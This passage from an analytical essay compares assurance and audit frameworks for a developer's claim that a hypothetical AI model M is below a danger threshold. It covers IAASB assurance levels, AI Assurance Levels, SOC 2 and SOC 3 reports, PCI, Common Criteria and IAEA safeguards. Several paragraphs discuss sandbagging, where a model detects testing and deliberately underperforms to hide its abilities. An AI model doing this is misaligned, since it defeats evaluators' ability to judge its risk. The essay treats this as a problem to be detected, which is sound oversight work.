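| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's claim that M is below T is fairly stated in all material respects." | The claim holds, and the reviewer did enough work to make a material error unlikely |
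| Limited assurance | "On the basis of the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that M has reached T." | The reviewer did a meaningful but smaller amount of work and found no material error |
| Qualified, reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of not testing M with the planning tool, M is below T in all material respects." | The claim holds apart from the stated gap, on which the reviewer takes no position |
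| Qualified, limited assurance | "Except for the possible effects of not testing M with the planning tool, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that M has reached T." | The smaller amount of work turned up no material error outside the stated gap |

### The expectation gap

Accountants use "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an assurance report promises and what the reviewer has undertaken to do. A reader might mistake reasonable assurance for a guarantee, or not notice that limited assurance is weaker. Either kind of statement about M could appear under the headline "Independent reviewer clears M", and the reader would have to notice the double negative in the limited-assurance statement to tell them apart.

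When reviewers judge materiality, the IAASB lets them assume a reader who has reasonable knowledge of the subject, studies the information with reasonable diligence, and understands both materiality and the uncertainties in measurement. A specialist at an insurance company might fit that description, but most people who hear about M in the news won't.

The standard's reporting rules are meant to narrow the gap. Besides the warning that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, they require a reviewer who uses a symbol, such as a website badge, to make a written report readily available with it. If the law prescribes wording that readers might misunderstand, and further explanation wouldn't help, the reviewer must turn down the engagement unless the law requires the reviewer to accept it. But these measures only help people who read the report. A developer's announcement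 may quote just the conclusion, without the summary of work that readers need to interpret it.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, designed for AI companies. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company's safety and security. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and accepts less without verification.

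| Level | Typical time | Access | Scope | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safety filters off; a small amount of internal information | One AI system and the decisions about it | Takes the company's statements largely at face value; can't detect intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; staff interviews | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
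| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to model internals and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | All company activities | Can catch most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Designed to catch active deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

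The wider scope at higher levels is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main public model is well controlled but never learn about an internal model with fewer restrictions. An auditor might also test a model without the extra tools that customers use with it. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the tested model is the one the company has deployed.

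At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on representations, the company's formal assurances about facts such as how it trained the model. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical party in a high-stakes situation. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could one day help verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

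Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that had built a system within three months of the state of the art in the previous year. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and said only some very recent assessments had reached it. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting company secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible, and the most optimistic dates they gave were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4.

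Cost is part of the reason for starting at a low level. Their estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

### Why the two scales don't line up

The IAASB levels, limited and reasonable assurance, describe how much risk of error remains in the conclusion on a given claim. The AALs combine that risk with how much of the company the auditor examined and how hard the company could have tried to deceive the auditor. AAL-1 is therefore not equivalent to the IAASB's limited assurance, although it has the same name, and reasonable assurance is not equivalent to a higher AAL.

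An auditor with AAL-1 access might therefore be able to give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as M's score on a particular test. An auditor with AAL-3 access might be able to give only limited assurance on a broad one, such as the claim that nobody at the company has ever bypassed a safety rule.

ISAE 3000 and the AALs also differ on deception. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement can be intentional or unintentional, so a reviewer who gives reasonable assurance has to reduce the risk of both to an acceptably low level. AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so it is hard to describe even AAL-2 as reasonable assurance on a claim that a dishonest developer could easily fake.

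The AALs also don't fix the wording of a conclusion. In Brundage and colleagues' examples, an AAL-1 auditor reports finding "no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which resembles a limited-assurance conclusion. The AAL-2 auditor reports that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. This second conclusion doesn't cover whether the system is dangerous, although it sounds stronger, so a reader of an AAL-2 report would still need to check what the auditor had concluded.

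### Whether anyone can give reasonable assurance about M

A sceptic could argue that no reviewer can honestly give reasonable assurance about M yet. AI evaluators have no settled way to measure "meaningful help to a novice", so two competent reviewers might disagree about the same evidence. M might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. More testing of the same kind wouldn't reduce this risk much, because a model that detects one test will probably detect the next.

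If the sceptic is right, limited assurance isn't available either. Under the IAASB's rules, criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other, and a lack of evidence doesn't justify moving from reasonable to limited assurance. Even the more cautious conclusion "we found no evidence that M has reached T" depends on a T that nobody has defined properly.

Reasonable assurance has never required perfect measurement, and the IAASB lists the nature of the subject among the reasons it falls short of certainty. This allowance suits ordinary imprecision, such as a score that might be off by two points, better than it suits the possibility that a model is hiding its abilities. Hidden abilities could reverse the conclusion, and the reviewer has no agreed way to estimate how likely they are.

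The developer would do better to make a narrower claim. ISAE 3000 allows a reviewer to give assurance on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect, though the report may need to say that it doesn't cover the rest. The developer could claim that M, with its safeguards removed and a stated set of tools attached, scored below 60% on a particular test in September 2026. Different reviewers could agree on whether this was true and could rerun the test to check. The claim would still be true if M had recognised the test and performed below its ability, because the claim concerns only the score.

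The reviewer could also give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance, which the standard permits. For M, the reviewer might give reasonable assurance on the score and limited assurance that M passed a published set of checks for sandbagging. The reviewer would give no conclusion on whether M could help a novice make a weapon. Some sandbagging checks need access to the model's internals, so the reviewer might need something like AAL-2 access for that part.

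A reviewer can assure the narrower claim, but the reader must still judge from the score how dangerous the model is. A low score is less reassuring if the test often misses dangerous models, even if the reviewer checked the marking carefully.

Narrow claims also let a developer pick the evidence that looks best. The IAASB suggests that a reviewer asked to cover only part of a subject consider whether that part meets readers' needs, and whether the company has left out more significant activities with less favourable results. So before confirming M's score on one test, the reviewer should find out which other tests the developer ran and how M did on them.

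## Restricted SOC 2 reports and public SOC 3 summaries

Anyone who reviews M in confidence has two audiences: the few people who may see the details, and everyone else. Accountants who examine the computer systems of service companies have the same two audiences, and they can write two documents from one examination. A SOC 2 report gives customers the details, and a SOC 3 report gives the public a short version. (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls.)

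Suppose a hospital wants to store patient records with a cloud company. The hospital can't inspect the company's servers, and the company wouldn't want every customer to try, so the company hires an accounting firm to examine its controls. These are the rules and safeguards that protect the system, such as closing a worker's account when the worker leaves. The accountants judge the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023), using whichever of those five categories the company picks. They provide reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance.

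Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* traces SOC reports to the misuse of an older standard, SAS 70. The AICPA issued SAS 70 in 1992 for reporting on suppliers' controls that could affect their customers' financial statements. Buyers later took SAS 70 reports as evidence of good security, although each supplier chose which controls to include and the auditor looked only at those. In 2010 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three reports: SOC 1 for financial controls, SOC 2 for security and related matters, and SOC 3 as a public summary of SOC 2.

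### The parts of a SOC 2 report

METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is a convenient example because METR is an AI evaluator. Developers give it access to unreleased models and want to know that it can keep their secrets. Insight Assurance, a Florida accounting firm, examined METR's evaluation platform as it stood on August 1, 2025, and signed its report that December.

The report includes a short management assertion, in which METR confirms "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that its description of the platform is accurate and that its controls are suitably designed. The auditor checks this claim, so it corresponds to the developer's claim that M is below T. SAS 70 didn't require a written assertion, and Zeltser considers the requirement an improvement because it makes the company formally accountable for what it claims.

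METR also wrote the system description, which is about a dozen pages long. It covers the servers, the software, the roles of some 30 staff, and procedures such as who may approve code changes. It lists the kinds of data METR holds, the most sensitive of which include information about the performance, identity or even existence of unreleased models. It also defines the system's boundary and lists the controls that other parties must supply. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform, must guard its data centres and destroy old hardware.

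The auditor, Insight Assurance, concludes that METR's description meets the AICPA's criteria and that the controls were suitably designed. The firm warns that people make mistakes and get around controls, and that a control that is adequate today may not be later. It also notes that METR wrote the description for a broad range of readers, so it may leave out something that a particular reader cares about.

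The last part lists each control under the criterion it serves. Under the integrity criterion, for example, METR lists background checks on new employees and confidentiality agreements for contractors. In some SOC 2 reports, the auditor also describes its tests of each control and their results in this part. METR's report has no such tests because it is a Type 1 report.

Every SOC 2 auditor uses the AICPA's criteria, one set for the system description and another for the controls, so a reader can compare companies. The AICPA proposed revisions to both sets in late 2026 and is accepting comments on the control criteria until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* and *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

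### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. METR requires staff to remove a departing employee's access within three days. A Type 1 auditor asks whether this rule would keep former employees out if everybody followed it. A Type 2 auditor also samples people who left during the period and checks when each lost access.

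Type 1 and Type 2 reports are worded differently. Insight Assurance concludes that METR's controls were suitably designed to meet its commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but does not say whether they did. ANS (2025), a British IT services company with a Type 2 report, asserts that its controls "operated effectively throughout the period" from August 2024 to July 2025. In the Type 2 report of QuesTek (2026), an American materials-design company, the heading of the final section mentions "tests of controls" as well as the controls.

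A Type 1 report is quicker to get because it doesn't require a year of records. It suits a company whose controls are new, but it doesn't show customers that anyone follows them.

### Who may read the report

Insight Assurance says it wrote METR's report for METR's management, users of the platform, business partners exposed to risks from it, practitioners who serve those users and partners, prospective users and partners, and regulators. The list doesn't include journalists or concerned citizens. Intended readers must also understand the system, the limits of internal controls, and how METR's controls depend on those at AWS.

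The formal reason for restricting SOC 2 reports is that uninformed readers could misunderstand them. Blanco and Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to their written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, describes the reports as suitable only for parties who know the system, its risks and how the controls address them. Someone without that knowledge might read a clean opinion on METR's platform and assume that the auditor had also visited Amazon's data centres. Companies also want to keep the reports private because a network diagram and a list of security tools would be useful to an attacker.

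Before sending out a SOC 2 report, a company usually asks the reader to sign a confidentiality agreement or accept one online. This agreement protects the company's secrets and is separate from the auditor's restriction, which concerns who can properly rely on the report. Prospective customers can therefore read the report before they buy anything, as long as they agree not to share it. If one of them shares it anyway, the company can sue but can't undo the disclosure.

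Some organizations don't require the agreement. METR has put its restricted report on its website, and so has OneTrust (2025), a privacy-software company. The cover page of OneTrust's report prohibits unauthorized distribution. Anyone can read these reports, but the auditors wrote them only for the specified readers.

### The public version

*SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*, a guide from the accounting firm Withum, explains that an auditor must carry out the steps of a SOC 2 examination before producing a SOC 3 report. According to the audit firm Schellman, the SOC 3 report keeps the auditor's opinion and management's assertion, shortens the system description, and omits the tests and their results. IBM's *SOC 3 Report Relevant to Security and Availability*, which covers its public cloud for six months of 2025, opens with the auditor's report and the assertion and puts the rest in attachments.

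| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's assertion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System description | Full | Full | Shortened |
| What the auditor concludes | The design was suitable on one date | The design was suitable and the controls worked over a period | The controls were effective |
| Tests and results | None | Listed control by control | Left out |
| Readers | Specified parties | Specified parties | Anyone |

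The AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* calls SOC 3 reports "general-use", meaning the auditor doesn't limit who may rely on them. They are for people who don't need the detail in a SOC 2 report or couldn't make good use of it. Linford & Co, an audit firm, says companies typically use them for marketing.

### One failed control, seen by two readers

Suppose a company stores test questions for AI evaluators and has the same three-day rule as METR. During the year, 200 people leave. The auditor checks 25 of them and finds that 24 lost their access on time. The other, a contractor, kept a working account for 41 days, with access to a folder of unpublished biology questions. The logs show that nobody used the account, and the company's quarterly account review caught the mistake. The auditor decides that the controls as a whole still met the criterion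 and gives a clean opinion.

In the SOC 2 report, a customer can read the rule, the test, the exception and probably the company's explanation. If one in 25 is typical, about eight of the 200 leavers kept their access too long, though a sample this small leaves the true number very uncertain. A customer whose questions were in that folder might ask for the logs, write new questions, or switch to another company. Readers of the SOC 3 report learn only the auditor's honest conclusion that the controls were effective, which gives them no reason to ask about the folder.

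Both groups of readers would learn of a more serious failure, because the auditor would have to qualify the opinion itself. The company might then decide not to publish a SOC 3 report. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor would probably never have noticed the contractor's account, because the auditor would have judged the three-day rule without checking who had left.

### Card payments and certified products

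The payment card industry also splits its reports. Companies that handle card data must follow a security standard called PCI DSS. An assessor records the detailed results of an on-site visit in a report on compliance, and a shorter attestation of compliance summarises them. In *What are the accepted PCI documents?*, the payment company Adyen says that it accepts only an attestation from its "Level 1" clients, signed by both the client and the assessor. It tells clients to keep the full report confidential and promises never to ask for it.

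The PCI DSS Attestation of Compliance is less public than a SOC 3 report. The PCI Security Standards Council intends it to be shared with organisations that request it (*Is the PCI DSS Attestation of Compliance intended to be shared?*, 2023). According to the Council's *Can sensitive information be redacted from the PCI DSS Attestation of Compliance*, a company may redact the city where its data centre is located or the technology it uses, but should not redact the scope, the outside service providers, the summary of the assessment or the signed conclusions, because recipients need them. An AI developer could agree to similar redaction rules before a review starts, which would leave less to argue about once the results are in.

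Under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of products such as smart cards, a licensed laboratory tries to break the product and records its work in an evaluation technical report. This report stays confidential because it contains the manufacturer's designs and the laboratory's attacks. A certification body, often a government agency, reads the report and checks the laboratory's work, then publishes a certification report that identifies the product version and the conditions under which the certificate holds. If AI reviews worked this way, a private laboratory would test M, and a government institute would read all the evidence before signing the public statement.

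### Two documents about M

Under the SOC model, one engagement would produce a full report on M and a public statement with the same conclusion. The full report would contain the questions, M's answers, the methods testers used to remove its safeguards, and every exception. A regulator, a government AI institute, and perhaps a few customers with vetted staff could read it. The public statement would identify the version of M, the threshold, the dates, the level of assurance, the exclusions, and the conclusion.

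Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, but add a lightly redacted version between the full report and the public summary, for other employees and relevant government bodies. The company would publish the summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. Disputes about redaction would go to arbitration until a standard-setting body exists to write rules. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot assessment of several developers, also calls for clearer standards on what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

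The model's main attraction is that somebody besides the reviewer sees the evidence. Suppose M still had a safeguard switched on by mistake in one of ten test sessions. The reviewer might call this immaterial and sign a clean conclusion. A virologist at a government institute who read the full report might notice that this was the only session on the hardest step and ask for it to be rerun. Brundage and colleagues want the full report to be detailed enough that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion.

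The public benefits only if the people who see the full report can act on what they find. A customer who dislikes a SOC 2 report can decline to do business with the vendor without telling anyone else. If the virologist's confidentiality agreement forbids her to dispute the public statement, her doubts don't help anyone outside. She would need either permission to disagree publicly or a regulator with the power to delay M's release.

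The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 reports applies well to AI evaluations. A low score on a biology test describes M on the day of the test. A claim that the developer's filters blocked dangerous requests from March to August needs evidence from the whole period. A reviewer who had read only the filters' design document could say at most that the filters would work if the developer ran them as described. Developers often rely on both kinds of claim for the same model, so a public statement should specify which of them the reviewer tested.

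Other parts of the SOC model apply less well to AI evaluations. The AICPA's criteria apply to every company that gets a SOC 2 report, whereas each AI developer writes its own threshold. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI that is detailed enough to use. SOC 2 auditors also mostly check whether people followed procedures, and a similar check of M's evaluation would not establish whether M could help somebody make a weapon.

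Leaks of the full report on M would also do more damage than leaks of a SOC 2 report. METR can put its SOC 2 report online without endangering lives, but the full report on M might contain working answers to questions about pathogens. Ordinary confidentiality agreements with prospective customers would be far too weak to protect it. The developer would have to restrict the report to people with security vetting, which would exclude most of the readers SOC 2 was designed for.

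But the biggest difference is that the customers who ask for a SOC 2 report are the ones whose data would leak, and they can refuse to buy. SOC 2 therefore works largely through the market, and Zeltser describes it as the baseline expectation for software companies that sell to large businesses. Someone who dies in an epidemic that M helped to start may never have heard of the developer, let alone had a contract with it. M's paying customers face no more of that risk than anybody else, and may care much more about price and speed. Giving those customers the full report would do little for the people at risk, who need a government or some other body to demand it for them.

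### What the company can leave out

Zeltser mainly objects that the company still defines the system's boundary and selects the auditor. It also decides how its controls meet each criterion, so it has a reason to prefer controls that produce favourable evidence. Examinations vary in rigour, and auditors who work fast and please their clients win repeat business. The AICPA has responded by cataloguing common deficiencies and requiring peer reviewers to look at firms' SOC work.

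METR's report shows how much the boundary matters. The examination covered one platform and one of the five categories, security. METR included its production systems and left out developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. METR (2026) later disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers got into a server that a researcher had set up personally to run AI agents, after a fault silently switched off its login page. Over three weeks, they spent about $600,000 of METR's credits on public models. In May, METR found that a bug in its public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models, though it believes the attackers never got any.

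Neither incident shows that Insight Assurance was wrong, because both happened months after the examination date and METR doesn't say whether either weakness lay inside the boundary the firm examined. But a developer that shares secrets with METR would care about a breach on either side of that boundary, and a Type 1 report on the production platform provides little information about a researcher's own server. METR has since tightened its rules on putting company credentials on outside machines and hired a security lead.

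A company can also leave its subcontractors out of the examination. Its management chooses between the inclusive method, which covers the subcontractors' controls, and the carve-out method, which excludes them. METR carved out AWS, so Insight Assurance did not evaluate Amazon's controls and gave its opinion on the assumption that they worked. METR checks on Amazon by reading Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year. This is sensible, since a 30-person charity could hardly audit Amazon, but a reader who wants to know whether the whole arrangement is secure needs both reports.

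An attestation doesn't have to let a company carve out its suppliers. Blanco and Best also describe another AICPA report, SOC for Cybersecurity, which normally covers a whole organisation and is suitable for general readers. Management must take responsibility for every control in its security programme, including those an outside firm operates. The company can still narrow the examination to one business unit, but it can't exclude a supplier's controls within that unit.

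A carve-out could do much more harm in a review of M. Developers hire specialist firms to run some of their biology tests, and rent computers from cloud companies that may hold a copy of the model. If a contractor had run the hardest tests on M and the reviewer examined only the developer's own work, the statement that M is below T would depend on results the reviewer never checked. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list each exclusion and the reason for it, including any refusal of access. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the work, which would let the reviewer extend the review to the contractor.

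## IAEA safeguards conclusions drawn from confidential data

Governments rely partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, to check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't turning nuclear material into bombs. Unlike a customer who distrusts a SOC 2 report and can buy from someone else, a country can't opt out of the danger if its neighbour secretly builds a nuclear weapon. The Agency calls its accounting and inspection work "safeguards", a term unrelated to the safeguards built into AI models. Its inspectors see plant designs and stock records that the public never sees, and once a year the Agency publishes short conclusions that cover about 190 countries.

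### From a country's own figures to a public sentence

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards start with the country's own figures. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) reports that 2,177 users of controlled material filed 4,958 accounting reports with it in 2025. It sent the necessary ones to the IAEA.

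The accounts work like a shop's stock check. For each plant and period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 108 kg has 2 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). The difference may be plutonium stuck in the pipes, measurement error, or plutonium that somebody took.

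Inspectors compare these books with the material. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation to check what is inside, and send small samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few invisible particles can show that a plant enriched uranium further than the operator declared.

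Analysts in Vienna combine these results with satellite images, trade records and other information about the country. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the Agency can draw a conclusion only after it has carried out enough safeguards activities, evaluated all the relevant information it has about the country, and dealt with any anomalies. It must also decide whether anything it found amounts to a safeguards concern.

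In its Statement for 2022, the IAEA (2023) first reported that it had found "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material" for a group of countries, then concluded "on this basis" that the material remained in peaceful activities. An accountant giving limited assurance would make only the first statement. The Agency's positive conclusion is reasonable only if its inspectors would probably have found signs of a diversion if one had occurred.

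### Who sees the evidence

Paragraph 5 of *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, requires the Agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The Agency may not pass on what it learns to any country, organisation or person, with a few exceptions. It can give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work. It can also publish summary figures on nuclear material if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree. An older safeguards text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, also binds staff personally, allowing them to disclose secrets only to the Director General and to colleagues he has authorised.

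Each year the IAEA writes a detailed Safeguards Implementation Report on its inspection work and the problems it met. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013), the Board normally takes note of the report in early June and lets the IAEA publish a Safeguards Statement, with some background and a summary. The rest normally stays with the IAEA's member countries.

Confidential details still get out. Someone leaked the whole report for 2012 to the media, and commentators turned first to the section on "areas of difficulty", which discussed countries that reported late. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is also online, although its cover restricts it to official use. These leaks are less dangerous than a leak of the full report on M, since even the restricted IAEA report doesn't need to include plant designs or instructions for making a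 weapon.

### The grades of conclusion

The Agency draws two main conclusions. The narrower one is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The "broader conclusion" is that *all* nuclear material did, so it also covers material the country might have hidden. A country can receive the broader conclusion only if it has in force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

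The table shows the conclusions for 2025, as Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) summarised them when the Agency published its Statement in June 2026.

| Agreement in force | Countries | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; the Agency is still evaluating whether there is undeclared material |
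| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 1 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities at facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect; no conclusion for material at some of the others |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 11 | None |
| Voluntary agreement, for nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the country withdrew it as its agreement allows |
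| Agreement on specific items, for countries outside the NPT | 3 | The safeguarded material, facilities and other items remained in peaceful activities |

Another three NPT members have no safeguards agreement in force, so the Agency drew no conclusion about them. The figures leave out North Korea, where the Agency carried out no inspections.

A country can receive a low grade without the IAEA suspecting it. The 11 countries without a conclusion use an old version of the "small quantities protocol", an arrangement that suspends most reporting and inspection for countries with little or no nuclear material. In 2005, the Board decided to replace that version. The IAEA has since announced that it can no longer draw conclusions for countries that still use it, because it can check so little there.

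Ukraine has an Additional Protocol but didn't get the broader conclusion for 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) explains that conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from checking some of its declared material. The Agency found nothing in Ukraine that would raise a proliferation concern, but a reader who knew only that the broader conclusion was missing could easily assume that it had.

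### What the inspectors could have missed

The Agency sets goals for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot ...", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The definition allows for material lost during manufacture. Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing.

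| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals reflect how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists the pessimistic assumptions behind them, which are that the country has already built all the facilities it needs, tested its processes, and made and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. Even so, the goals aren't strict enough to guarantee a warning. The Agency estimates that a country in this position could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, well within the one-month goal. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki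 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, which is less than one significant quantity.

Detection probability depends partly on how many items the inspectors check. Suppose a store holds $N$ identical cans, somebody has emptied $d$ of them, and inspectors pick $n$ at random. The probability that they miss every empty can is approximately:

$$\beta \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{d}$$

If the store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief has to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors who open 87 cans have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty cans. With 32 cans the chance is about 50%, and with 11 it is about 20%. A thief could instead take 40 g from every can. Opening more cans wouldn't expose this theft unless the inspectors could measure a 2% shortfall in each.

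If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a large plant therefore have to rely more on cameras, seals and watching the process.

These figures make the Agency's conclusion more concrete. For the store with 200 cans, "no indication of diversion" might mean that inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing within a month if someone had emptied four cans. The published goals show what the Agency was trying to detect, but not whether inspectors met those goals at any particular plant.

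### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities, mainly to check the fuel for its research reactors. They found the declared material in place and reported no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors were visiting. The outside world learned the programme's full size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

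The earlier conclusions about declared material were largely accurate, but many people had read them as evidence that Iraq wasn't trying to build a bomb. Iraq's safeguards agreement in principle covered all its nuclear material, declared or not, but routine inspections went to agreed points at declared facilities, and the Agency had few ways to look for anything else.

The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to close this gap. A country that adopts it has to report on parts of its nuclear industry that may hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge components. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice or less, and take environmental samples there. They still can't go anywhere they like at any time. Adopting the protocol is voluntary, and 44 of the 182 countries in the table with comprehensive agreements have no protocol in force.

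### Iran and the missing conclusion

Iran is the country in the table with the partial conclusion. In June 2025, days before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi reported that Iran had stockpiled over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. He warned that the Agency couldn't give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve outstanding questions.

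On June 12, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing started that morning. The Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities after the attacks but kept them out of the damaged ones. By March 2026, the IAEA had gone more than eight months without access to the enriched uranium, though it normally aims to check the most sensitive kind every month (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied to one request with a letter, quoted in the Agency's June report, that called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks (IAEA, 2026). According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research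 group, the Agency stopped its verification work in Iran when a second war began on February 28.

In November 2026 Grossi reported that the Agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts the unverified stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 at 60% enrichment, which is more than ten significant quantities.

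Grossi's sentence, like an accountant's disclaimer, leaves open whether Iran has diverted anything. The uranium may be under rubble. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan. Inspectors couldn't check some declared material in either Iran or Ukraine, but the Agency called its lack of access a matter of serious proliferation concern only for Iran, so readers can tell that it sees the two cases differently.

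The Institute for Science and International Security complains that the Agency's June report gave much less detail about where the uranium was than the Agency's head, Grossi, had given in interviews. The Agency may have good reasons to keep impressions out of a formal report, but readers then have to follow the news to learn what he thinks. If an AI reviewer signed a cautious statement about M and hinted at more in interviews, readers would have the same problem.

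### Why governments take the conclusions seriously

The IAEA has a treaty right to inspect. A government can still refuse, as Iran has, but refusing may breach its obligations, and other governments can respond. AI reviewers mostly work by voluntary agreement, so a developer that turns one away may not have broken any rule.

The Agency also uses the same definitions for every country and publishes what it counts as a significant quantity. AI developers write their own thresholds, so "below the threshold" can mean something different at each company. The Agency has been less open about how it plans its work for individual countries than about its definitions. When it set out to tailor inspections more closely to each country, some governments worried that it would treat them unequally. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*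 (2014) answered their requests for clarification, but the Agency marked it as restricted.

The IAEA reports its findings to a board of governments, which can act on them. In September 2026, the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. These governments have political interests, and some are Iran's enemies, but they also have reasons to challenge a conclusion that looks too generous. Nobody with similar authority reads the work of most AI reviewers.

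Governments have their own satellites and spies, and can contradict the Agency if it misses something. This independent check can also make inspection harder. In November 2026 the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran objected that inspectors might start gathering intelligence for Washington. Grossi wrote to Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. The Business Times notes that military action had followed the Agency's findings twice in 18 months, so a government could fear that what it tells inspectors will help someone choose military targets.

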